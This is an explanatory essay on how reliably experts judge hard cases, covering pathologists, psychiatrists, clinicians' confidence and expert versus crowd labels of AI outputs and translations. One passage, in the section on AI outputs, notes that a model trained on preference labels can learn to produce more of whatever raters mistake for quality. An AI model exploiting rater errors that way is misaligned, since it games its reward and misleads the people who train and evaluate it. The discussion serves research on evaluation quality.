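The appearance of breast tissue varies continuously from normal to malignant, and three lines divide that range into the four categories. In a simple model, readers agree less often on slides closer to a line, even though their skill stays the same. Suppose each reader perceives a slide's position on the range with some random error. If the slide lies two standard deviations of that error from the nearest line, and the other lines are far away, a reader puts it on the correct side 97.7% of the time and two readers agree 95.5% of the time. At half a standard deviation, the figures fall to 69% and 57%. Two readers agree half the time on a slide exactly on the line.

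Atypia falls between less severe and more severe diagnoses, and readers misclassified it in both directions. If the category is narrow, most atypia slides are close to a boundary with another diagnosis. Benign tissue and invasive cancer are at the ends of the range, so those slides can be far from any boundary.

Pathologists also agree less on difficult skin lesions. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, had eight expert pathologists examine 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 64% of the moles, but on only 10 of the 73 (14%) non-invasive melanomas, which fall between a mole and an invasive melanoma. Unanimous agreement on invasive melanomas rose with thickness, from 22% of tumours no thicker than 1 millimetre to 81% of those more than 4 millimetres thick. For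 a third of the thin tumours, no diagnosis received five or more of the eight votes.

The most experienced pathologist decided the 72 cases without a majority, so the official answers for those cases depended on one person's threshold. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and non-invasive melanoma less often.

Elmore's colleagues analysed transcripts of 16 hours of their specialist panel's meetings to find out why its members had disagreed (Allison, Reisch and colleagues, 2014, *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*). Some disagreements came from poor slides and some from the way the team had coded written diagnoses, which a standard form could fix. The disagreements that came from the pathologists themselves were mostly differences of opinion about whether a slide met the criteria for a diagnosis, most often atypia. But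 in one case, two of the three specialists missed a tiny area of invasive cancer, so a majority vote would have been wrong. All three accepted the cancer diagnosis once they discussed the slide.

Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same feature. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, gave 13 British and Irish breast specialists ten slides on which a local group had already failed to reach consensus. Their agreement was 64.1%, with a kappa of 0.22. Some took a loss of the cells' usual orientation as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign of its absence. After two meetings, agreement rose to 77.2% and kappa to 0.6. The majority changed from "atypia" to "no atypia" on two slides, although fewer specialists voted the second time. The researchers could not use patient outcomes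 to determine which majority was right, because they had chosen only patients whose follow-up was clear.

There is only modest evidence that better written rules would resolve disagreement among pathologists. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine pathologists from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States graded 425 cases with a kappa of 0.50. Adjusting for their different national guidelines raised kappa only to 0.53.

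Diagnostic boundaries also shift over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread old slides without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the growths that doctors had called atypical moles 20 years earlier. This may reflect a change in what pathologists call melanoma more than mistakes by either group, so labels from one decade can be a poor reference standard for the next.

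### The same pathologist, months later

The B-Path researchers had 49 pathologists read the same 60 glass slides twice, at least nine months apart, to test whether they agreed with their own earlier diagnoses. They would if pathologists disagreed with each other mainly because each had a personal but stable standard.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
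| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign | 84% | 77% |

On atypia, pathologists disagreed with themselves 47% of the time and with each other 57% of the time. Stable differences between pathologists can account for only about ten of the 57 percentage points, so most of the disagreement would remain even if one person read every slide. However, some pathologists may have changed their standards over the nine months.

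Extra readings would average out some of this variation but would not show whether the usual diagnosis predicts cancer better than the unusual one.

### Two clinicians, one patient

Psychiatrists make similar judgements without a slide to examine. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, researchers tested its reliability at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing earlier diagnoses. The interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, so patients could give a different account the second time. The kappas below come from *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013).

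| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (children) | 0.61 | 0.45, 0.71 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 |
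| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.18, 0.76 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 |

The kappa paradox does not explain the low kappa for depression. Clinicians diagnosed depression in 19 to 37% of adult patients, depending on the site, and autism in 19 to 24% of children, yet the kappa for autism was much higher.

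For a diagnosis with prevalence p, the probability that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis is p + κ(1 − p). At the Houston site, 42% of patients had PTSD and kappa was 0.69, so the second clinician would confirm 82% of PTSD diagnoses. Depression at the same site had a prevalence of 36% and a kappa of 0.25, so the second clinician would confirm 52% of depression diagnoses.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to how few patients had only one disorder. One clinician might diagnose a patient with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would then agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses. The pattern of kappas at Houston fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

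Critics objected both to the low kappas and to the labels attached to them. The trial researchers called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". A letter written before the results came out, reposted as *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2018), pointed out that researchers studying children's skin lesions had called 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* cites the 0.28 for depression as an example of the low reliability critics complained about. The trial researchers had expected lower kappas than in the previous edition's trials, which used carefully selected patients and trained interviewers. In many of those earlier trials, two clinicians rated the same recorded interview, so the patient's answers could not vary.

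That is a fair reason not to compare the two sets of numbers directly, but some diagnoses are unreliable even with a standard interview. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people went through the same interview twice, and kappas ranged from 0.90 for PTSD down to 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

Psychiatric categories divide a continuum too. In *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, parents of 288 children rated nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3 on two occasions, one to two weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between the totals was 0.83. If scores this reliable were normally distributed and split at the median into a yes-or-no diagnosis, kappa would be (2/π) × arcsin(0.83), or 0.62. The parents' answers would be the same, but small changes that crossed the cut-off would count as complete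 disagreements.

### How far this applies to AI outputs

Agreement on preference labels also depends on the mix of cases, so a developer who measures it on everyday prompts learns little about how raters will do when comparing two research plans of similar quality. The pathologists agreed less on difficult cases even though they had years of training and claimed an average of 16 hours of professional credit for the exercise. Low agreement on hard outputs is therefore weak evidence that a company hired bad raters, and replacing them with specialists may help less than the company hopes.

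A company could easily copy the use of repeat readings by showing raters some of the same pairs of outputs again months later. It would then find out how much of their disagreement comes from stable differences in taste.

The percentages themselves do not apply to preference labels. Pathologists in the B-Path study could give any of four diagnoses, so 48% on atypia is well above the 25% they would get by picking at random. A rater who guesses between two outputs is right half the time.

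Preference labels also avoid one source of disagreement in the medical studies, because a rater comparing two answers does not need to know where a category begins. Two pathologists with different thresholds for atypia could still agree on which of two slides looks worse. Outputs of similar quality remain hard to compare, just as slides near a diagnostic threshold are hard to classify.

Pathologists grade biopsies along roughly one scale, from benign to invasive, using written criteria. With chatbot answers, one can be more accurate while the other is clearer, so two raters who notice both facts can still choose differently. Psychiatry is a closer comparison because two clinicians can see the same symptoms and still diagnose differently. One may attribute a patient's low mood to PTSD, while the other adds a diagnosis of depression.

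The analogy is weakest once training begins, because a model trained on preference labels can learn to produce more of whatever raters mistake for quality, whereas tumours do not grow more of a harmless feature when pathologists give it too much weight. Raters' error rate on the model's old outputs may then underestimate their error rate on its new ones, even if they are as careful as before.

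## When experience and confidence track accuracy

A company with no ground truth to check its labels against can still hire raters with long experience and ask them how sure they are of each choice. This helps only if experienced or confident people are right more often. Psychologists and doctors have been testing this for about seventy years, and have found that such people are clearly more accurate in some kinds of work but barely better than anyone else in others.

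### Clinical judgement against simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people. Grove and Meehl define both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks over the information, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the mechanical method, often called statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the information. For example, a parole officer could interview a prisoner and form an opinion, or add up points for age and previous convictions.

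Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas for outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they predicted better in almost every case (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009).

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 63, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the other 65 showed no real difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Some of their largest advantages were in predicting college grades, suicide attempts and how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital.

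Clinical experience may still have value. Clinicians matched the formula in nearly half the studies, and the formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein add that these studies found no cases of clinicians missing a strong clue that the formula had used. The available clues were mostly weak. Statistical analysis can identify weak clues that a person would overlook, and a formula gives them the same weight every time. The studies also didn't compare clinicians with beginners, so an experienced clinician could be less accurate than the formula and still be more accurate than a novice.

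A 1970 experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg shows how much consistency matters. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation for each clinician that predicted the clinician's judgements from the 11 test scores. The equations were fitted without using the correct diagnoses, but on new patients they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

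This is possible because the equation leaves out the clinician's random error. Suppose that 70% of the variance in a clinician's judgements comes from using the test scores consistently, and the rest is noise. If the consistent part has a correlation of 0.40 with the truth, the clinician's actual judgements have a correlation of only 0.40 × √0.7, or 0.33. An equation that reproduces only the consistent part has a correlation of 0.40. A reward model can similarly smooth out raters' random errors. But an equation fitted to judgements also copies systematic errors, such as ignoring how common an outcome is, which Meehl complained about.

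### Two conditions for learning to judge

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were usually good. When they compared their evidence, they mostly agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition, though they had expected to disagree.

They set two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning that what the expert can observe has a stable connection with what is true or will happen. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

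Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took the nurses through specific cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

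Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because large historical events are too complex for anyone to predict far ahead. An uncertain environment can still have valid cues. In poker, for example, a good player loses many hands but knows which bets pay off over time.

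People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked". A company could create one by accident if it rewarded raters for matching the majority. Raters would get quick, clear feedback, but they would learn from it to predict one another.

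Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different fields. Decision-making researchers had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while those studying thought had looked at fields such as physics. The review sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed.

| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
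| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

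The first group mostly judges things that don't change while someone examines them, and the second mostly predicts what people will do. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

Occupation is still too broad a category for judging skill, which varies by task. Auditors can be good at checking money owed to a firm and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. Since the same person moves between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, neither the expert nor an employer can easily tell where the skill ends.

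Accuracy can vary widely within a single job. *Correlates of Diagnostic Accuracy in Patients with Nonspecific Complaints* (Hertwig, Meier and colleagues, 2013) mentions unpublished data from emergency departments in which doctors misdiagnosed fewer than 10% of patients overall, but about 53% of those with vague complaints such as weakness or dizziness.

### What years of practice add

People can learn quickly when the cues are valid and someone tells them the answers. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), Dutch medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and then another 10 without help. They chose from five options, and CT scans had confirmed the correct diagnoses. Interns who received no feedback on the first 20 got 49% of the final 10 right. Those told only whether each answer was right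 or wrong got 65%. Those who also received an explanation of the correct diagnosis got 68%, which was not significantly higher.

Years of work without this kind of feedback may add much less. Hertwig and colleagues gave 112 physicians the written histories of six emergency patients with vague complaints. Two experts had determined the diagnoses from hospital reports and 30 days of follow-up, so they had information the physicians lacked. On average, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time, and those with more years of clinical experience did slightly worse (r = −0.25).

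This correlation doesn't show that practice makes doctors worse. It accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy, and older doctors may have trained differently or work in different specialties. Emergency physicians and internists got an average of 2.2 of the six cases right, compared with 1.5 for family practitioners. Hospital doctors probably see more patients like these and find out sooner what was wrong with them.

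Other studies have found no benefit from experience. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients, and their accuracy did not depend on their experience. A list of possible diagnoses, shown before they began gathering information, raised accuracy by six percentage points. The B-Path pathologists who saw the most breast biopsies agreed with the expert panel somewhat more often than those who saw the fewest, but weekly caseload, unlike years since qualifying, measures current practice on the same task.

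Staal and colleagues note that clinicians rarely learn how their diagnoses turned out, especially the wrong ones, because patients go elsewhere or get better on their own. Clinicians tend to take the lack of feedback as a sign that they were right, so their habits can strengthen over a long career without ever being tested.

### Code, medical advice and research proposals

The two conditions can help a company decide how far to trust experience in a particular rating job. Raters who compare short pieces of code are in a good position to judge them accurately. If a user wants a function that sorts a list of dates, the rater can run both versions and see which one works. Programmers have also had this kind of feedback thousands of times, often within seconds, so they have probably learned to spot many mistakes just by reading.

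That experience covers some questions about code better than others. Programmers find out immediately whether a function crashes on an ordinary input. They may wait years to find out whether it is easy to maintain, and a security flaw may stay hidden until somebody exploits it. A rater who is excellent at predicting test results could therefore be a poor judge of which version is more secure. A company that asks raters only which answer is better gets both judgements mixed into one label.

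Medical advice is a mixed case. A doctor comparing two chatbot replies to a user who has been tired for several weeks can recognise a dangerous dose or a false statement about a common drug, and medical training gives good reason to trust those judgements. But the doctor cannot examine the user or ask a question, and will never learn whether the user got better. After ten thousand comparisons, the doctor would be faster and perhaps more consistent, but would have no more evidence about which replies help people.

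How well the doctor's clinical skill carries over to labelling depends on the complaint. In a study by Hertwig and colleagues, 111 of 112 physicians recognised a heart attack when the history described a man with burning chest pain that spread to his jaw and arm. The same physicians averaged 34% on the vague complaints. A medical degree is therefore a good reason to trust a label on the chest-pain reply but a weaker reason to trust one on the reply about tiredness, although the dataset would list both as expert labels.

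Reviewers of research proposals get the worst feedback on their judgments. Results can take years and depend on who does the work as well as on the idea. Rejected proposals usually produce no results, so reviewers rarely learn that they turned down a good one. They quickly learn what other reviewers thought, but this may mainly teach them the tastes of their field.

Proposals are more predictable than long-term politics, though. In the test with pairs of AI research ideas, a language model trained on earlier outcomes picked the winner far more often than the experts did, so the descriptions must have contained some valid cues. Kahneman and Klein would expect a statistical method to outperform people here, because the regularities are weak and people have trouble finding them and using them consistently.

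Many companies also cannot meet the requirements for using a formula, which Kahneman and Klein say include a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Short AI experiments can meet the first two, because someone can run both ideas and record the scores, but a plan for a ten-year research programme cannot. Where outcomes are available, the company could also train its raters by asking them to predict the result of each experiment and then showing them the actual result.

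### Confidence on easy and hard cases

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training by watching them in field tests and interviewing them, and he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed the assessments had almost no predictive value. He believed the statistics but felt just as sure about the next candidates. He called this the illusion of validity.

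Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when pieces of information fit together well, even if every piece is flimsy or repeats the others. An answer from long practice also feels much the same as one from a crude shortcut. They therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the expert's chance to learn from it, and giving little weight to the expert's confidence.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated rater reports being 80% sure of each of 100 labels, about 80 of them are right. In a 2013 experiment, researchers tested the calibration of 118 American general internists with four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received each case in stages, from the patient's history to the definitive tests, and after each stage they listed possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

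| | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two easier cases | 55.3% | 7.2 out of 10 |
| Two harder cases | 5.8% | 6.4 out of 10 |

Accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while confidence fell by less than one point on the ten-point scale. If a confidence rating of 6.4 means 64% sure, the physicians were overconfident by 58 percentage points on the harder cases. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so the wrong diagnoses that most needed checking were less likely to be checked.

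The study used only two hard cases, and 5.8% is an extreme result. The illnesses chosen may have looked like more common ones, in which case the physicians' confidence would have been reasonable for most patients with those symptoms. A confidence score of 6.4 is also not quite the same as a stated probability. The figures are good evidence that confidence can be badly misplaced on some hard cases, but they cannot show how often such cases occur.

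Staal and colleagues cite 2005 research by Friedman and colleagues as further evidence that clinicians are often overconfident. Staal's team also tested whether feedback could improve interns' calibration on chest X-rays. They measured calibration with R², which here shows how closely the interns' average confidence followed their average accuracy. R² was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 for interns who were told whether they were right, and 0.19 for those who also received explanations. On easy X-rays, it rose from 0.06 to 0.22 with full explanations. On difficult ones, it stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 regardless of feedback.

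This may make the feedback look less useful on hard cases than it was. The final test contained only two difficult X-rays, so an intern's accuracy on them could only be 0, 50 or 100%, which leaves little variation to correlate with confidence. R² also compares interns with each other, so it doesn't show whether each intern was more confident on the X-rays they got right, and it would not fall if every intern were 20 points too confident.

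The averages suggest that the interns noticed some of the difficulty. They got 65% of easy X-rays right, with an average confidence of 6.3 out of 10, and 40% of difficult ones right, with an average confidence of 5.4. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy on the easy X-rays but was about 14 points too high on the difficult ones. The best quarter of interns were underconfident and the worst quarter overconfident, but Staal and colleagues warn that people who prefer the middle of a scale would produce the same pattern.

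### Confidence that does carry information

The B-Path pathologists gave a confidence score for every slide, and these scores were informative. Their diagnosis matched the expert panel on 79% of the 5,640 readings they were more confident about, and on 60% of the 1,260 they were less confident about. (The published table labels the more confident group "low", because a score of 1 meant "very confident".)

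By these figures, about 70% of the readings that differed from the panel (about 1,180 of roughly 1,700) still came from the more confident group. That group had a lower error rate but was more than four times as large as the less confident group.

Pathologists also reported whether they wanted a second opinion. They wanted one for 36% of readings, which included about 53% of all disagreements with the panel. They matched the panel on 63% of those readings and 82% of the rest, about the same gap as for confidence. Wanting a second opinion identified more of the disagreements than low confidence did, mainly because pathologists reported it more often.

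A general question about confidence would have been much less useful. About 93% of the pathologists described themselves as confident in assessing breast tissue, and that doesn't help predict which slides they will get wrong.

Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues found a similar pattern in skin cancer diagnosis in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* (2025). They showed 157 dermatologists and trainees magnified photographs of suspicious patches on the face and collected 2,445 judgements. The reference standard was laboratory examination of the tissue. This standard is imperfect because pathologists often disagree about early melanoma, but the dermatologists could not see the tissue, so they were not simply repeating the pathologists' judgement.

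When the task was to separate melanoma from everything else, confident dermatologists were right 78.1% of the time, uncertain ones 65.9% and those who were not confident 61.4%. About 42% of the images showed melanoma, so someone who called every patch harmless would be right 58% of the time. The least confident judgements were barely better than that. Perceived difficulty worked at least as well. Accuracy was 82.3% on patches that the dermatologists called easy and 62.9% on those they called difficult. (The paper's methods section describes the coding of the difficulty scale inconsistently, but these results only make sense if "easy" means easy.)

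Experience raised dermatologists' confidence but not their accuracy. Those with less than a year's practice using the magnifying instrument were confident in 28% of their judgements, compared with 64.5% for those with more than eight years. Both groups were correct about 71% of the time.

The experienced group seemed better at knowing which patches they could judge. Their accuracy was 79% when they were confident and 58% when they were not, a gap of 21 percentage points. The newest group's accuracy was 76% when confident and 68% when not, a gap of eight points. Some of these groups are small, and the gap did not grow steadily with experience, but it was wider in every group with more than a year's practice. Experience may therefore make a rater's confidence more useful even if it doesn't improve the average label.

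Confident mistakes were also more dangerous. When the patch was in fact a melanoma, confident dermatologists recommended only watching it in 32% of cases, compared with 14% for less confident dermatologists, who more often asked for another kind of scan.

### Difficulty that a rater can see

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a rater can be consistently overconfident and still be more confident when right. Someone who claims 95% certainty on labels that are right 79% of the time, and 85% on labels that are right 60% of the time, is badly calibrated, but a company could still use those scores to decide which labels to check first. The internists' confidence scores also moved in the right direction, but far too little.

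A likely reason for the rest of the difference is that some hard cases look hard and others don't. Doctors can see when a slide falls between two diagnoses, but an illness that closely resembles a common one gives them no sign that the case is hard. Kahneman and Klein make a similar distinction. Experts can be good at noticing that a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern, because they are comparing it with cases they have seen, but they are much worse at telling which of their hunches come from skill.

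A well-known puzzle has the second kind of difficulty. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, and the question doesn't feel like a close call, but the right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities get it wrong, even though checking takes a few seconds.

The simple model of a reader judging which side of a line a slide falls on can include both kinds of difficulty. Assume readers feel more confident when a slide appears further from the line. If a slide is truly one standard deviation of reading error above the line, it appears there on average, and readers get it right 84% of the time. If a misleading feature then makes the slide look three standard deviations lower, it appears on average two standard deviations below the line, and readers get it right only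 2.3% of the time. They are also more confident than before, because the slide looks further from the line.

Reporting confidence honestly would not help with the second slide, because the reader would need to know that the feature is misleading or look at different evidence.

None of these studies sorted cases by whether their difficulty was visible, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The B-Path results are also limited because the panel examined the same slides as the participants. If a feature misled both, a confident wrong reading would count as a match. Confidence might then partly predict agreement with other pathologists, which is less valuable than predicting the truth. The dermatologists' results are more reassuring on this point because their reference standard came from tissue they had not seen.

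Preference labeling can also involve both kinds of difficulty. A rater who finds two stories equally good knows the choice is close, but one who has never heard of the American Heart Association's sugar limits has no reason to doubt an answer that attributes them to the World Health Organization, and could choose it with complete confidence.

An overall check could easily miss this. Suppose 80% of pairs are ordinary, and on those, raters are confident 70% of the time. They are right on 90% of their confident labels and 60% of the others. The other 20% of pairs contain a hidden error, and on those, raters are confident 90% of the time but right only 20% of the time, whether or not they are confident. Across all pairs, confident labels are right 73% of the time and unsure ones 57%, so confidence looks useful even though it doesn't predict accuracy on the pairs with hidden errors. Before using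 confidence to filter or weight labels, a company should therefore test it separately on pairs with planted errors where the choice doesn't look close.

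## How experts and crowd workers judge AI outputs

A company that doubts its raters can hire experts instead. Experts cost more than crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and usually have no special training, so it matters how much the two groups' labels differ. It also matters whether experts agree with one another, because if they don't, the labels will depend on which experts the company hires.

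### Two pools of raters, one set of answers

The public dataset MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged every pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. MultiPref's creators assumed that raters in the same pool do not vary and left it to others to check. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) checked this and found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs.

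Raters could also call a tie, so in some of these cases one expert picked a winner and the other did not. Agreement was still low. About 26% of MultiPref labels are ties, and raters chose the second answer 1.78 times as often as the first. Random labels in those proportions would match 36% of the time, so the experts' kappa is roughly 0.2.

Jha compared the labels of two experts with those of two crowd workers. Because a split between two raters leaves no majority, the comparison used only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

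Jha calls the 9.2% reversal rate a floor, because pairs on which neither pool split are probably easier to judge. Across all 10,461 pairs, the rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analyst treats splits. Counting every split as a tie gives the lowest figure, because it divides the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 pairs. The highest figure comes from a rule that chose the first answer whenever a pool split between the two, which produced many winners that the pool had not agreed on.

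The reversals may have little to do with expertise. Suppose every rater, expert or crowd worker, independently picks the more popular answer 82% of the time. Any two raters would then agree on 70% of answer pairs, and the two pools would still pick opposite winners on about 9% of the answer pairs where each pool was unanimous. Regrouping the four raters into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker, could settle this, but Jha does not report that comparison. If the mixed pairs contradicted each other just as often, the cause would be variation between individuals. MultiPref also has no independent record of which answer was better, so it cannot show which pool was right.

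Raters in the dataset also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which offers a clue to why individuals differ. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, applied a rule to these judgements under which an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the rule used a rater's own judgements of the criteria, it contradicted that rater's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When it used the average of the other three raters' judgements, it contradicted the rater's choice in 780 cases (28.8%). The gap was similar when the rule used just one other rater's judgements.

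This suggests that raters disagree mostly about the qualities of the answers, such as which is more truthful, and less about how much truthfulness should count. But the test is biased toward that conclusion, because the rule gives no result when one answer is more helpful and the other more truthful, which is when raters' priorities would matter. Some raters may also have picked a winner first and then filled in the criteria to match.

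### Why a ranking can survive when labels do not

Jha also ranked the six models by average win rate, once using the experts' labels and once using the crowd workers'. The two rankings were identical, as they were for the six models in MT-Bench.

Averaging explains most of this. Each model in MultiPref took part in about 3,500 comparisons. Suppose switching from crowd workers to experts changes the winner in 300 of them, and the model gains 160 wins and loses 140. About one label in twelve is different, but the model's win rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. Reversals mostly cancel out when they are about equally common in both directions. In the real data, switching pools changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, while one of the gaps between neighbouring models was 11.1 points.

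The identical rankings were also partly luck. Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that a change of pool would swap them. A longer leaderboard packs more models into the same range of win rates, so smaller shifts can reorder it. For evenly spaced models, Jha calculates that the probability of at least one changing place is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty. The 28% figure is too low for the six real models, which were not evenly spaced, because the chance of any swap must be at least the 38% for the closest two. The probability still rises with the number of models, so identical rankings of six models are weak evidence that a public leaderboard with dozens would keep its order.

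Averaging doesn't help people who rely on individual labels. Developers often test an AI judge, a model that compares outputs in place of a person, by counting how often it matches human labels. Jha tested three judges, and all of them matched the crowd workers' majority more often than the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A judge's measured agreement with people therefore depends partly on whether the developer hired experts or crowd workers.

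### Difficulty and the gap between models

The two pools disagreed about equally often whether the models were close in quality or far apart. Jha sorted the pairs into thirds by the difference in quality between the models. The pools' majority labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% of those in the middle and 51.4% of those from the most unequal models. This counts against the simple explanation that raters disagree mainly because some choices are close, since closely matched models should then produce more disagreement.

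However, the gap between two models only crudely measures how hard a particular choice is. A strong model and a weak one may answer an easy question equally well, and the weak model sometimes gives the better answer. These rates are also about twice the 23.6% for unanimous pairs, so they must include many pairs where a pool was split and its label came from a tie-breaking rule. Those pairs add disagreement to each third and could hide a modest effect of difficulty.

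Texts that divide AI models can also divide experts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts used written rules to classify 20 texts: the ten on which AI models had agreed with one another most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second. A typical difference would be smaller, because the researchers chose the extremes.

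### Professional translators and everyone else

Machine translation researchers have compared experts with crowd workers for years, and in one well-known case the rankings changed when experts replaced crowd workers. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. It used ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, with two or three sets by people and the rest by machines. Professional translators marked the errors in each sentence. A major error usually lowered the score by five points and a minor one by one point.

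The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the competition's own raters did not. For Chinese to English, those raters were crowd workers. They ranked the only human translation they scored last of nine, and their overall ranking was negatively correlated with the professionals'.

The two groups had also done different tasks. The crowd workers compared each translation with another English version and did not have to read Chinese, while the professionals worked from the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues therefore asked new crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to score the translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. For English to German, the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, with the three human translations at the top. The crowd workers' averages ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, so they barely distinguished the translations,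 and they ranked two machine translations above one of the human ones.

That human translation was deliberately free, because linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. If so, the crowd workers' error is systematic. Professionals may also be biased, perhaps towards the conventions of their trade, but in the main test they could lower a score only by pointing to a specific error.

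Machine translation has improved since 2020, and the remaining errors are harder to find. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 English–Russian translations, two for each of 300 passages. Professional linguists marked the errors, and so did native Russian speakers with good English but no translation training. The table compares each group's work with a professional linguist's.

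| Raters | Linguist's errors they also marked | Linguist's serious errors they also marked | Same choice of better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Untrained, seeing both translations | 39.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Untrained, seeing one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| The competition's annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 42.7% |

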